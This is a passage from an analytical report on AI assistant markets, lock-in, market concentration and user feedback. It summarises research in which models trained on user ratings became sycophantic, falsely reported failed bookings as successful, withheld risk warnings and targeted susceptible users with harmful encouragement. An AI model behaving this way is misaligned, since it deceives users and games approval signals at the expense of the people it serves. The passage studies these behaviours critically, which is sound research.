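Habit and attachment also keep people from switching. The #Keep4o protesters wanted one particular model, which no rival could sell them. MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) found that many consumers were settling into routines with a preferred chatbot by September. According to a16z, a venture capital firm, fewer than 10 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider for most of 2025. The Decoder later reported that about 20 per cent of weekly ChatGPT web users also used Gemini, Google's assistant. Someone who already uses two assistants has done much of the work of switching, so if the two figures are roughly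 comparable, consumers were becoming less tied to one service.

Retention figures are harder to interpret, because stronger lock-in and a better product would both raise them. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that six-month retention of new users on Claude's website rose from 25 to 45 per cent.

Businesses have more to rebuild. Burnat and Davidson list workflows, fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own data), prompt libraries and the software that depends on the model's output. A prompt that staff have adjusted for one model may work badly on another, so the business has to retest each one. If a company has 300 prompts and each takes two hours at $80 an hour, testing alone costs $48,000. Switching to a rival that saves $2,000 a month would recover this after two years, by which time both providers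 will probably have replaced their models. A business that uses agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, must also move permissions and records of past work, and it risks a serious mistake during the change. Software that connects to several models makes it easier to redirect requests, but the business must still retest its prompts. The best time to leave is when the provider retires a model, since the business must then retest its prompts anyway.

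A public body has to deal with contracts, tenders and staff training, but the inequality can also fail if d counts only the body's own benefit. Suppose a benefits system costs claimants $5 million a year in wrongly stopped payments, and replacing it would cost the agency $2 million. For the public as a whole, the replacement pays for itself in under five months. But if the agency's budget records the $2 million and none of the claimants' losses, the agency has no financial reason to switch. Governments can bear large switching costs when they want to, as President Trump's order to phase out Anthropic's technology showed, but that order arose from a dispute between a supplier and the state, not from people harmed by the system.

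### How lock-in can weaken monitoring

Burnat and Davidson modelled mathematically what happens after an organisation (the deployer) adopts an AI system it cannot easily replace. The provider first chooses how open the system is to auditing, t, and how much effort to put into reducing harm, e. The deployer adopts the system if t meets a fixed procurement requirement, then decides how closely to monitor it, m. Harm occurs with probability θ − e, where θ is the risk if the provider does nothing. Evidence of harm becomes available with probability 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where α and β measure how much auditing and monitoring help. A regulator can impose a penalty only when there is evidence.

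A deployer benefits from monitoring because evidence lets it recover part of its losses. The model assumes that a switching cost of s reduces the recoverable fraction from δ to δ/(1 + s), on the reasoning that a customer who cannot leave has little leverage. A locked-in deployer therefore monitors less and produces less evidence, which lowers the provider's expected penalty and gives it less reason to reduce harm. The provider makes the system exactly as auditable as procurement rules require, because making it more auditable would cost money and expose the provider to more penalties. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the provider meets the visible requirement but reduces harm less than would be best for society.

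In the worked example, the initial risk of harm is 60 per cent and full prevention would be best. With a switching cost of s = 9 and no independent auditing, the provider reduces the risk only to 37 per cent. Cutting s to 1 reduces it to 27 per cent. Solving the same equations with s = 0 gives about 21 per cent, so even free switching would leave about a third of the original risk. Strong independent audit rights would eliminate the harm in the example at any switching cost, because they produce evidence without the deployer's help.

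These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real systems. The link between lock-in and weak monitoring is also partly an assumption built into the formula for δ. Lower switching costs help an affected person only to the extent that the deployer shares the loss. If an agency loses almost nothing when it wrongly stops a payment, it has no reason to monitor, whatever its switching cost, and the risk in the example stays near 42 per cent.

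### How concentrated the market is

Switching also requires an alternative service. Nolan (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates that ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of the AI assistant market at the end of May 2026, Gemini 27.7 per cent and Claude 10.3 per cent. In November, EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported much greater concentration, with no rival reaching 10 per cent. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions across six services in September.

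The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Using Sensor Tower's figures, the three leaders contribute 46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 3,026. Sunil reports that each remaining assistant had under 5 per cent, so together they add at most 75. Using Graphite's figures, ChatGPT contributes 81² = 6,561, and the five others add between 72 and 181, depending on how they split the rest of the market.

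The 2023 US Merger Guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, and presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points. ChatGPT's share alone puts the index above 1,800 on either estimate. The threshold is used to screen mergers, and it is not illegal for a company to have a large share.

The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. According to Sensor Tower's announcement, its share measures unique users across apps and websites. Sunil gives 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, and dividing each number by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in each case. The shares therefore seem to count a person once for each assistant they use, however briefly. Graphite counts sessions, which gives more weight to heavy users.

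ChatGPT's users spend more time on it, about 215 minutes a month per person according to Huang, compared with 100 for Gemini and 120 for Claude. Weighting Sensor Tower's shares by those minutes raises ChatGPT's share of the three-way total from 55 to 71 per cent, which accounts for much of the gap. App use also matters. Graphite's earlier study, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, found that 83 per cent of AI use took place in mobile apps, and The Decoder reports over 100 mobile sessions a month per ChatGPT user, compared with about 50 per Gemini user. The marketing agency Momentic counts only web visits, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb, and its result falls in between.

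Graphite says that it could not check the mobile data and that its chief executive, who wrote the study, has a financial interest in AI use looking large. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) avoids both problems by using a February survey that asked US adults which chatbots they ever used. Because the answers overlap, the table converts them to shares by dividing each chatbot's figure by the total for all seven.

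| What is counted | When | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use each chatbot | February 2026 | 38% | 21% | 5% | about 2,300 |
| Users across apps and web | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,026–3,102 |
| Web visits | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,968 |
| Web and app sessions | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | about 6,630–6,740 |

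ChatGPT sent about 77 per cent of the visitors that other websites received from chatbots in April (Statcounter, 2026). Every measure is above 1,800. The lower figures show how many people have at least tried something else, and the higher ones show how much of their activity still depends on one provider.

In Momentic's figures, the index for web visits fell from about 6,040 in February 2025 to 3,840 in April 2026, then rose slightly. ChatGPT's share fell mostly because visits to Gemini and Claude grew. Its own monthly visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026. Some users certainly switched, as they did during the QuitGPT boycott, but the fall in share doesn't measure how many.

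### When a new product has the same fault

A person who switches products may still be using the same model. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, so a person who left ChatGPT for Copilot could still receive answers from an OpenAI model. Separately trained models can also make the same mistakes, because their developers use similar data and methods. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same or similar systems. This can lead to "outcome homogenisation", in which the same people get the bad result everywhere.

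Suppose two insurers each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of valid claims. If their errors are independent, a person who submits a valid claim to both has a 1 per cent chance of being refused twice. If both use the same model in the same way, the chance is 10 per cent. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring homogenisation by dividing the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate that independent errors would produce. The ratio here is ten, although neither insurer has become less accurate.

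*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture, in which firms rely on the same system, can be harmful even when that system is the best one available. In the paper's model, two firms hire from the same candidates, and each can use either its own evaluators or a common algorithm that is more accurate. Each firm may do better by choosing the algorithm, yet the two together can end up with worse hires than if both had used their own evaluators. This is because the second firm to hire benefits from an opinion independent of the first firm's, which the common algorithm does not provide.

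Evidence from real systems supports the concern about shared errors. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared commercial services for text, image and speech recognition. All of the available services failed on some of the same inputs, and improvements in a single service rarely reduced the number of these shared failures. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

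Users also gain less by leaving when rival systems share the same faults. If the subscriber in the earlier example thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival has the same fault, the expected gain from switching halves, so the fault must cost the subscriber $20 a month, instead of $10, before switching seems worthwhile. Some people will try the rival, find the same problem and conclude that all AI systems behave that way. Others will keep moving from one provider to the next, like the disappointed customers Hirschman described.

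### Would more competition align providers?

Two theoretical papers reach different answers because they place different obstacles in the market's way.

*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2023) models two platforms that compete for users. Each platform chooses a learning algorithm that must balance exploration (trying uncertain options to gain information) against giving users what already seems best. Each user then joins the platform that will serve them better, given the other users' choices. Recommendations improve with data, so a platform's quality depends on its algorithm and on how many people use it.

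With only one user, competition works perfectly, since the platform with the better algorithm wins. With many users and separate data, the outcome can range from the best that all users could achieve together to no better than what one user could get alone. Suppose a good algorithm gives each user a benefit of 8 when everyone uses it and 3 when only one person does, while a worse algorithm gives 5 when everyone uses it. If everyone is already on the worse platform, anyone who moves alone drops from 5 to 3, so nobody moves, although all would gain by moving together. Users in this model stay because of the data other users have generated, even though they face no ordinary switching costs.

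Sharing data between platforms removes that obstacle but creates another, because each user then benefits from exploration wherever it happens and would prefer that other people receive the uncertain recommendations. Platforms that compete for users therefore explore too little, and the result can still fall short of the best outcome. According to the paper, competition does not perfectly align the market with users' interests, whether or not platforms share data. The platforms in the paper learn from use much more directly than a chatbot that is already trained when it is released, so the data trap is probably weaker for chatbots than for recommendation systems.

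*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic. It studies a user who consults several AI systems, each with goals slightly different from the user's. Its main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's own. For example, two shopping assistants might both value what the shopper values, except that one adds a bonus for brand A and the other an equal bonus for brand B. If those are the only brands, averaging the assistants' goals adds the same amount to both brands, so the average ranks them as the shopper would.

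Competition among providers can then help correct a user who is heading for the wrong choice. Switching to the right choice would raise the weighted average of the providers' payoffs, so at least one provider would gain and has an incentive to supply the missing information. Under further assumptions about what the systems know and how the user learns from them, Collina and colleagues prove that the user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned system. They prove a similar result for a user who tests the systems and then chooses only one.

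The condition fails if both assistants favour brand A, because averaging two biases in the same direction can't produce a neutral result. Adding providers helps when their biases differ, but does little when they all earn money from the same advertisers or all benefit from keeping people in conversation. The results also assume that providers commit to how their systems will behave before the user chooses, so they don't cover a provider that treats people well during the trial and exploits them afterwards. Competition is therefore most promising for faults that differ between companies, among users who can compare systems and switch freely, and least promising for faults that the whole industry has a reason to share.

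### Making it easier to leave

Companies that want their rivals' users have begun to reduce switching costs. Anthropic offers a memory import tool for Claude, which gives the user a prompt to paste into their old chatbot. The old chatbot lists what it has stored about them, and the user copies the list into Claude. If this cut the subscriber's switching cost from $120 to $60, the decline they would tolerate would fall from $10 a month to $5. The tool depends on the old chatbot producing a complete and accurate list, which a user with no record of their own cannot easily check. It also does not reduce habit or attachment, and the new assistant will build up its own memory of the user.

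Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to an organisation, in a machine-readable form, and pass it to another. Regulators read "provided" to include records of a person's activity but exclude what the organisation has inferred from them. Chat logs should therefore be portable, but the profile an assistant derived from them may not be. Dorri and Zwick predict that enforceable portability and erasure rights reduce the harm from unequal memory. Nobody appears to have measured how these rights affect people's willingness to leave an AI service.

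For businesses, the main European law on switching is the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It covers "data processing services", a category legislators wrote with cloud computing in mind but that probably includes many hosted AI services. A supplier can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, and then normally has thirty days to complete the transfer. Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge for switching only to recover their costs, and after that date they may not charge for it at all. Software suppliers must also offer open interfaces and let customers export their data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of these duties for custom-built services and for smaller suppliers' existing contracts.

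These rules remove fees and contractual delays, which are only part of what ties a business to a model. The Data Act does not require a rival's model to respond to old prompts the same way, and it lets suppliers withhold trade secrets. The company with 300 prompts would still have to spend $48,000 on testing.

Interoperability rules address access to users rather than the transfer of data. The Digital Markets Act requires Google, as Android's gatekeeper, to give rival services the same access to the operating system's features as its own services have. This affects competition between assistants because, as Huang notes, integration with Android has supported Gemini's growth. The Act lists virtual assistants among the services it regulates but does not name chatbots, and most of its duties apply only to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers.

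The EU's Data Act gives switching rights to the customer. It can help a benefits agency change the supplier of its AI system, but a claimant whose payment the system has stopped cannot use it to make the agency switch. The portability right in Article 20 of the GDPR does not help the claimant either, because it excludes data that an authority processes to carry out its public tasks.

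## What ratings, complaints and protests tell a provider

Users who object can describe what went wrong, whereas users who cancel rarely say why they left. Chatbot users object mainly by pressing the thumbs-down button under a reply, writing to the company, or complaining in public. A company can ignore all three. Formal appeals and lawsuits are also forms of voice, but they come with rules that oblige somebody to answer.

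### Who hears an objection

Usually no person reads an individual rating. Software combines it with many others, and the company uses the totals to compare versions of a model or to train the next one. A thumbs-down on an answer about tax may mean the figure was wrong, the tone was curt, or the user disliked a correct figure. Companies still have good reasons to want ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that users provide them for free, satisfied users are good for business, and ratings could help a model adapt to each person.

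A report or support ticket can explain much more, because the user can attach the conversation, say what they expected and describe what happened when they followed the advice. But the ticket is private, so other people with the same problem cannot add to it. The employee who reads it can probably offer a refund or an apology but not retrain the model. Somebody has to read many tickets together to see a pattern, as with the forms that parents sent to HMRC.

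Public complaints can reach senior managers, journalists and rival companies at the same time. They also let users compare experiences, which helps identify patterns. But the people who post are a small, self-selected group, and they write for an audience, so a company that reads ten thousand angry posts learns what the angriest users want and very little about other users.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

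OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o involved both ratings and complaints. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the fullest account of what went wrong, reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates in two stages. It first shows the model examples of ideal replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI sets the weight of each. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and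 data freshness, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation shows how that can happen without anyone choosing to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. The candid reply has the higher combined score as long as ratings carry less than four-sevenths of the total weight. On matters of tone, though, the main signal may barely distinguish the two replies. If it scores them 1.0 and 0.95, the flattering reply scores higher once ratings carry more than one-seventh of the weight. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but the example suggests why a modest new signal could change the model's manner a lot without affecting its arithmetic.

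The update then passed OpenAI's checks. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the training had already rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, and a test that counts thumbs-ups cannot catch a fault that users approve of.

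The only warning came from OpenAI employees who had used the model at length. Some of these expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers from users over these impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

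Public complaint very probably prompted the reversal, although OpenAI does not say so directly. It credits early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback". The ratings it had collected before the release were favourable, so the feedback that alarmed it over the weekend was presumably of another kind. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mentions a public backlash against the update. The ratings themselves may instead have turned negative once people had used the model for longer than a test allowed.

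On either account, ChatGPT's users helped to cause the fault and helped to remove it, and the same person could easily have done both. A single compliment on a business plan looks deserved, so the user presses thumbs-up. The rating button gave users no way to compare that compliment with the ones other people received. When dozens of people post screenshots on social media of the same compliment for plans of very different quality, everyone can see that it means nothing.

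The correction was also helped by conditions that other faults may lack. The change was sudden and blatant, so users noticed it even though OpenAI had not announced it in advance, and the company had an earlier version ready to restore. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them, and to block a release on testers' judgment even when the A/B results look good. These promises give more weight to people who can explain what is wrong.

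### Approval of advice that does harm

The rollback dealt with flattery that people found ridiculous. Users find it much harder to object to milder sycophancy, because they tend to experience it as good advice. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 widely used models, including a version of GPT-4o that predated the April update. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

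Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments, fixing their analysis before they collected the data. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third in a *Science* paper with the same title, bringing the total to 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effects of the sycophantic replies in points on a seven-point scale.

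| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, style varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

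Participants who had received sycophantic replies were less willing to apologise or change, yet they rated the advice higher, trusted the model more and were more inclined to seek its advice again. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 50 per cent of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the other participants. Believing that an AI rather than a person had written the reply made participants trust it less, but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

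These results are a problem for exit as well as voice. If a fault makes people want to return, ratings and retention both improve, so the provider can't detect the fault from either.

However, the comparison exaggerates how much people like being flattered. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the second chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for eight rounds, which few people would enjoy. A tactful adviser who mentioned the other person's point of view might have scored as well as the flatterer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as support. The conflicts people brought to the live chat were also ambiguous by design, so some who felt more in the right may have been right. And participants only said they would use the model again; the researchers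 didn't observe whether they did. The experiments show that people prefer support to condemnation and that support changes what they intend to do, which is enough to make approval a poor measure of good advice.

Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with the experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant could leave people less able to judge or act for themselves. Examples include confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting them, and writing a complete personal message that the user appears to send unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and the problem became more common over time. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential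 for this harm. This correlation cannot show that the harmful element earned the approval, since conversations about relationships may attract warmer ratings anyway. But the ratings came from people using the assistant for their own purposes, which the experiments could not offer.

### How training on ratings can single people out

Ratings do the most damage when a developer trains a model to maximise them. Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its maker had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users played by a second language model, who gave especially good conversations a thumbs-up and especially bad ones a thumbs-down. The researchers then retrained the model on those labels, repeating the process until approval stopped rising.

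The conversations came from four settings, and in each the researchers had built in a plausible flaw in how users give feedback:

- In therapy-style chats, some users approved when the model encouraged a habit they were struggling with, such as drug use.
- In travel booking, the booking tool failed, but the user could not see this.
- In advice about risky actions, users who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation generously.
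- In political discussions, users approved of agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The booking assistant learned to report that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The adviser learned to leave out the dangers of what the user was considering.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sound advice.

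Suppose that 2 per cent of users are susceptible to encouragement and approve of it 95 per cent of the time, while other users approve of it only 10 per cent of the time. Both groups approve of sound advice 70 per cent of the time. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 70 per cent approval, and one that encourages everyone gets about 12 per cent. But a model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives the rest sound advice gets 0.98 × 70 + 0.02 × 95 = 70.5 per cent. The provider would see approval rise by half a percentage point and mistake the new version for a small improvement.

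A chatbot's ability to adapt to each person protects minorities from the spiral that Hashimoto and colleagues described, in which one model has to suit everybody, but it also lets training find a different weakness in each user. Complaints would be unlikely to reveal this, because the 98 per cent who received good advice would have nothing to complain about and the 2 per cent who received bad advice would be pleased with it.

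Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with limited success. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but raised the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led the trained model to manipulate people more subtly.

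All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers had asked for background details implying that the susceptible ones were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Real users seldom reveal this about themselves, although an assistant with a long memory of someone might infer it. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, especially the advice about risky actions. The experiment still shows that distorted feedback from a small group is enough to produce the behaviour, and that average approval will not reveal it.

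### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Just over three months after the sycophancy rollback, users protested to keep the model involved. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and testimonials, many under the tag #Keep4o. Within days, Sam Altman acknowledged the feedback and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an optional older model.

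*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* examines 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X during the first nine days. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13 per cent described the model as part of the person's work, about 27 per cent described an emotional bond, and some described both. One user had relied on the model as a partner in a creative business. Others wrote of losing a friend, and several had named their assistant and believed it could not exist on any other model.

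The study also examines what turned grief into a protest about rights. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights and consent (27.7 against 14.9 per cent). Among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6 per cent, though there were only 31 such posts. The two kinds of language also overlap, since a person who says that a company took away their choice is already close to saying that they had a right to it, so these figures are limited evidence of why people protested.

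The dispute continued after the restoration. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed it from August 2025 to March 2026. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Posting over the whole period peaked around that date, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

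The larger protest therefore achieved less. One possible reason is that OpenAI had already answered the complaint about sudden removal by giving users six months with the restored model and two weeks' formal notice. Another is that some early protesters had got used to GPT-5 or left, so that a smaller and more committed group was posting more often. Neither study can settle this, because the number of posts doesn't show how many customers were protesting. The 61,846 original posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each.

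Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts by topic, by the reasons people gave and by what they wanted. People made a specific demand in about 48 per cent of the posts. In 46 per cent of those, they asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent they asked for access to GPT-4o. In about 12 per cent they wanted fairer arrangements for moving to a new model, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement, and in only 1 per cent they sought compensation. Among posts that included a reason, the most common was trust or a continuing relationship, at 37 per cent, while in 28 per cent people said that nothing else was equivalent.

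These percentages are provisional, because Wu had checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts with one human coder, and agreement was moderate. The sample also leaves out anyone who protested without the hashtag. Only 2 per cent of posts were mainly about alternatives, but that share could be low even if many users had left, since someone who had happily moved to Claude would have little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o.

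Even so, OpenAI could learn much more from the campaign than from uninstalls or ratings, including which model people wanted, what they used it for, what they disliked about the replacement and how they wanted to hear about future changes.

### Defending a service or defending a fault

On a sympathetic reading, the protesters were customers defending something valuable. They had spent months learning how to work with GPT-4o, and a model that scores better on tests may still be worse for a particular novelist or lonely person. Wu argues that users know about effects on daily life that a company's own tests rarely capture, and that companies should collect this knowledge before making major changes. Some of the complaints are also valid whatever one thinks of GPT-4o, because users can reasonably expect notice before a tool disappears and expect to get the model they select from a menu.

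OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon. The post, later deleted, was a personal opinion, not company policy. On this reading, the people protesting GPT-4o's replacement were defending a fault in the model. A model that agrees with people and makes them feel understood will gain their trust and bring them back, so they will defend it passionately when its maker tries to replace it.

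The protesters' testimony cannot show whether the model really helped them or made them dependent, because people in either group would call it their safe haven. Measures that do not rely on users' own opinions would help, such as whether heavy users slept, worked and saw friends more or less after the model went away. Neither study collected such data.

The company is not a neutral judge either. Running an old model costs money and takes attention, and describing its users as unhealthily attached makes the model easier to withdraw. OpenAI had also known about GPT-4o's sycophancy since at least April, yet it kept the model as the default until August and sold access to it for another six months. A company convinced that its product was harming people would probably have moved faster.

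Both readings are probably true of different people. But restoring the old model gives it back to everyone who asked for it, whether or not it was helping them. OpenAI might have separated the groups better by keeping the old model available for creative and professional work while changing how it responded to distressed users. The mid-conversation switching OpenAI introduced in September resembles that policy, and protesters objected to it strongly. Of the posts that made a demand, 21 per cent opposed changes like this to the model's behaviour.

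### Why customers complain more to dominant firms

#Keep4o was a protest against the largest company in its market. Hirschman's theory leaves it unclear whether market power should increase complaints. Customers with few alternatives have more reason to speak up, but a firm that expects them to stay has less reason to listen, and people who expect to be ignored may not bother. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021), in *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, tackled the question with a mathematical model and four million tweets to or about US airlines.

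*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* models voice as part of a relational contract, an informal understanding that both sides keep because they expect to go on dealing with each other. When service slips, the loyal customer complains but stays. The firm makes amends, and if it doesn't, the customer leaves. Miller (2016), discussing the paper, draws out two implications: without loyalty, dissatisfied customers leave instead of complaining, and the contract is easier to sustain when the firm has more market power.

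A simplified version shows why. Let c be the cost of making amends, m the profit on each future purchase, n the number of purchases the customer would otherwise make, and p the chance that an ignored customer leaves. The firm should make amends if

p × m × n > c

Suppose making amends to a passenger who complains costs an airline $300, and a passenger who stays would take ten more flights. On a competitive route, the airline earns $20 a flight and an ignored passenger leaves with probability 0.9. It would expect to lose $180 by ignoring the complaint, so it does nothing. On a route it dominates, it earns $100 a flight. Even if only half of ignored passengers find another way to travel, it would expect to lose $500, so it makes amends. Passengers who understand this will complain only on the second route. But the airline's market power helps passengers who complain only up to a point. If only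 one ignored passenger in five could leave the dominated route, the expected loss would fall to $200, and the airline would do better to ignore them all.

In line with the prediction, Gans and colleagues found that people tweeted more when an airline's quality deteriorated, and that the increase was greater for airlines with a large share of the flights in a market.

Some of this should carry over to AI assistants. Subscribers deal with the same company every month, many are attached to it, and ChatGPT's market share is large on every measure. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users, it behaved much like the airline on a route it dominates. Restoring the model was also fairly cheap, because the company already had it.

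Three things weaken the comparison for misaligned systems. A passenger knows when a flight is late, whereas people who received sycophantic advice rated it highly, so a decline in quality may produce no extra complaints. An airline can also compensate one passenger without affecting the others, but an AI company that changes a model usually changes it for everybody, so it will weigh complaints against the preferences of people who liked the model as it was. Finally, the airline result shows how much people complained when service got worse, but not that the airlines with more complaints improved more.

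Under the inequality, people who have no commercial relationship with the organisation have the least reason to expect a response. A parent whose child benefit has been stopped brings HMRC no profit and cannot take the claim elsewhere, so p and m are both zero. A relational contract therefore gives HMRC no reason to respond, however much the parent complains.

### Being heard and being right

Providers listen most readily to feedback that takes little effort to process, threatens revenue or reputation, or asks for something easy to grant. These traits have little to do with whether the feedback identifies a real fault or whether acting on it would improve the system. In early 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings than to its own testers because the ratings were numbers it could use directly in training.

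Whether voice helps improve alignment depends mainly on what the speaker can know. If a booking assistant lies about a reservation, a traveller who rates it at the end of the chat won't discover the lie until they reach the airport. Asking the traveller a week later would expose the lie, so providers could repair some distorted feedback just by collecting it later. Waiting would help less with personal advice, because someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault may still believe it a year later, and may still recommend the chatbot.

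The other person in the quarrel might give a different rating, but no chatbot asks them for one. They miss out on an apology they would otherwise have received, and they may never learn that a chatbot advised against it. Ratings, complaints and protests come mainly from users, so a provider that responded perfectly to its users could still make the system worse for the people those users deal with. To detect this, the provider needs evidence that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as sycophancy tests that use independent judgments of who was in the wrong.

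## People who cannot leave

Most customers who face switching costs will eventually move to a rival if it is good enough. But a parent who gives up child benefit, or a patient who drops the only insurer their employer offers, may lose something that no service elsewhere could replace.

A person is dependent on a system when leaving it would mean losing something they cannot do without, and they could not get a substitute in time to prevent the loss. They might lose the money they live on, medical treatment, a home, their liberty or the right to stay in a country. A dependent population is a group of people in this position. Dependence varies with each person's circumstances, so an insurer can have some members who are dependent and others who are not. It also varies with timing, since a new policy that starts in January does not help a patient who needs surgery in October.

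Dependence can have four grounds, which call for different remedies.

| Ground | Example | What prevents leaving | What would make leaving possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal monopoly | Parent who lives partly on child benefit | No other body pays it | Another source of income |
| Practical necessity | Patient insured through an employer | Alternatives cost too much or start too late | Affordable cover that starts at once |
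| Custody or legal status | Prisoner or asylum seeker | Force, or the loss of legal protection | Release or secure status |
| Emotional attachment | Isolated user of a companion chatbot | Grief and loneliness | Time and other relationships |

The grounds can overlap. An asylum seeker who may not work depends on the state for food and housing as well as for protection.

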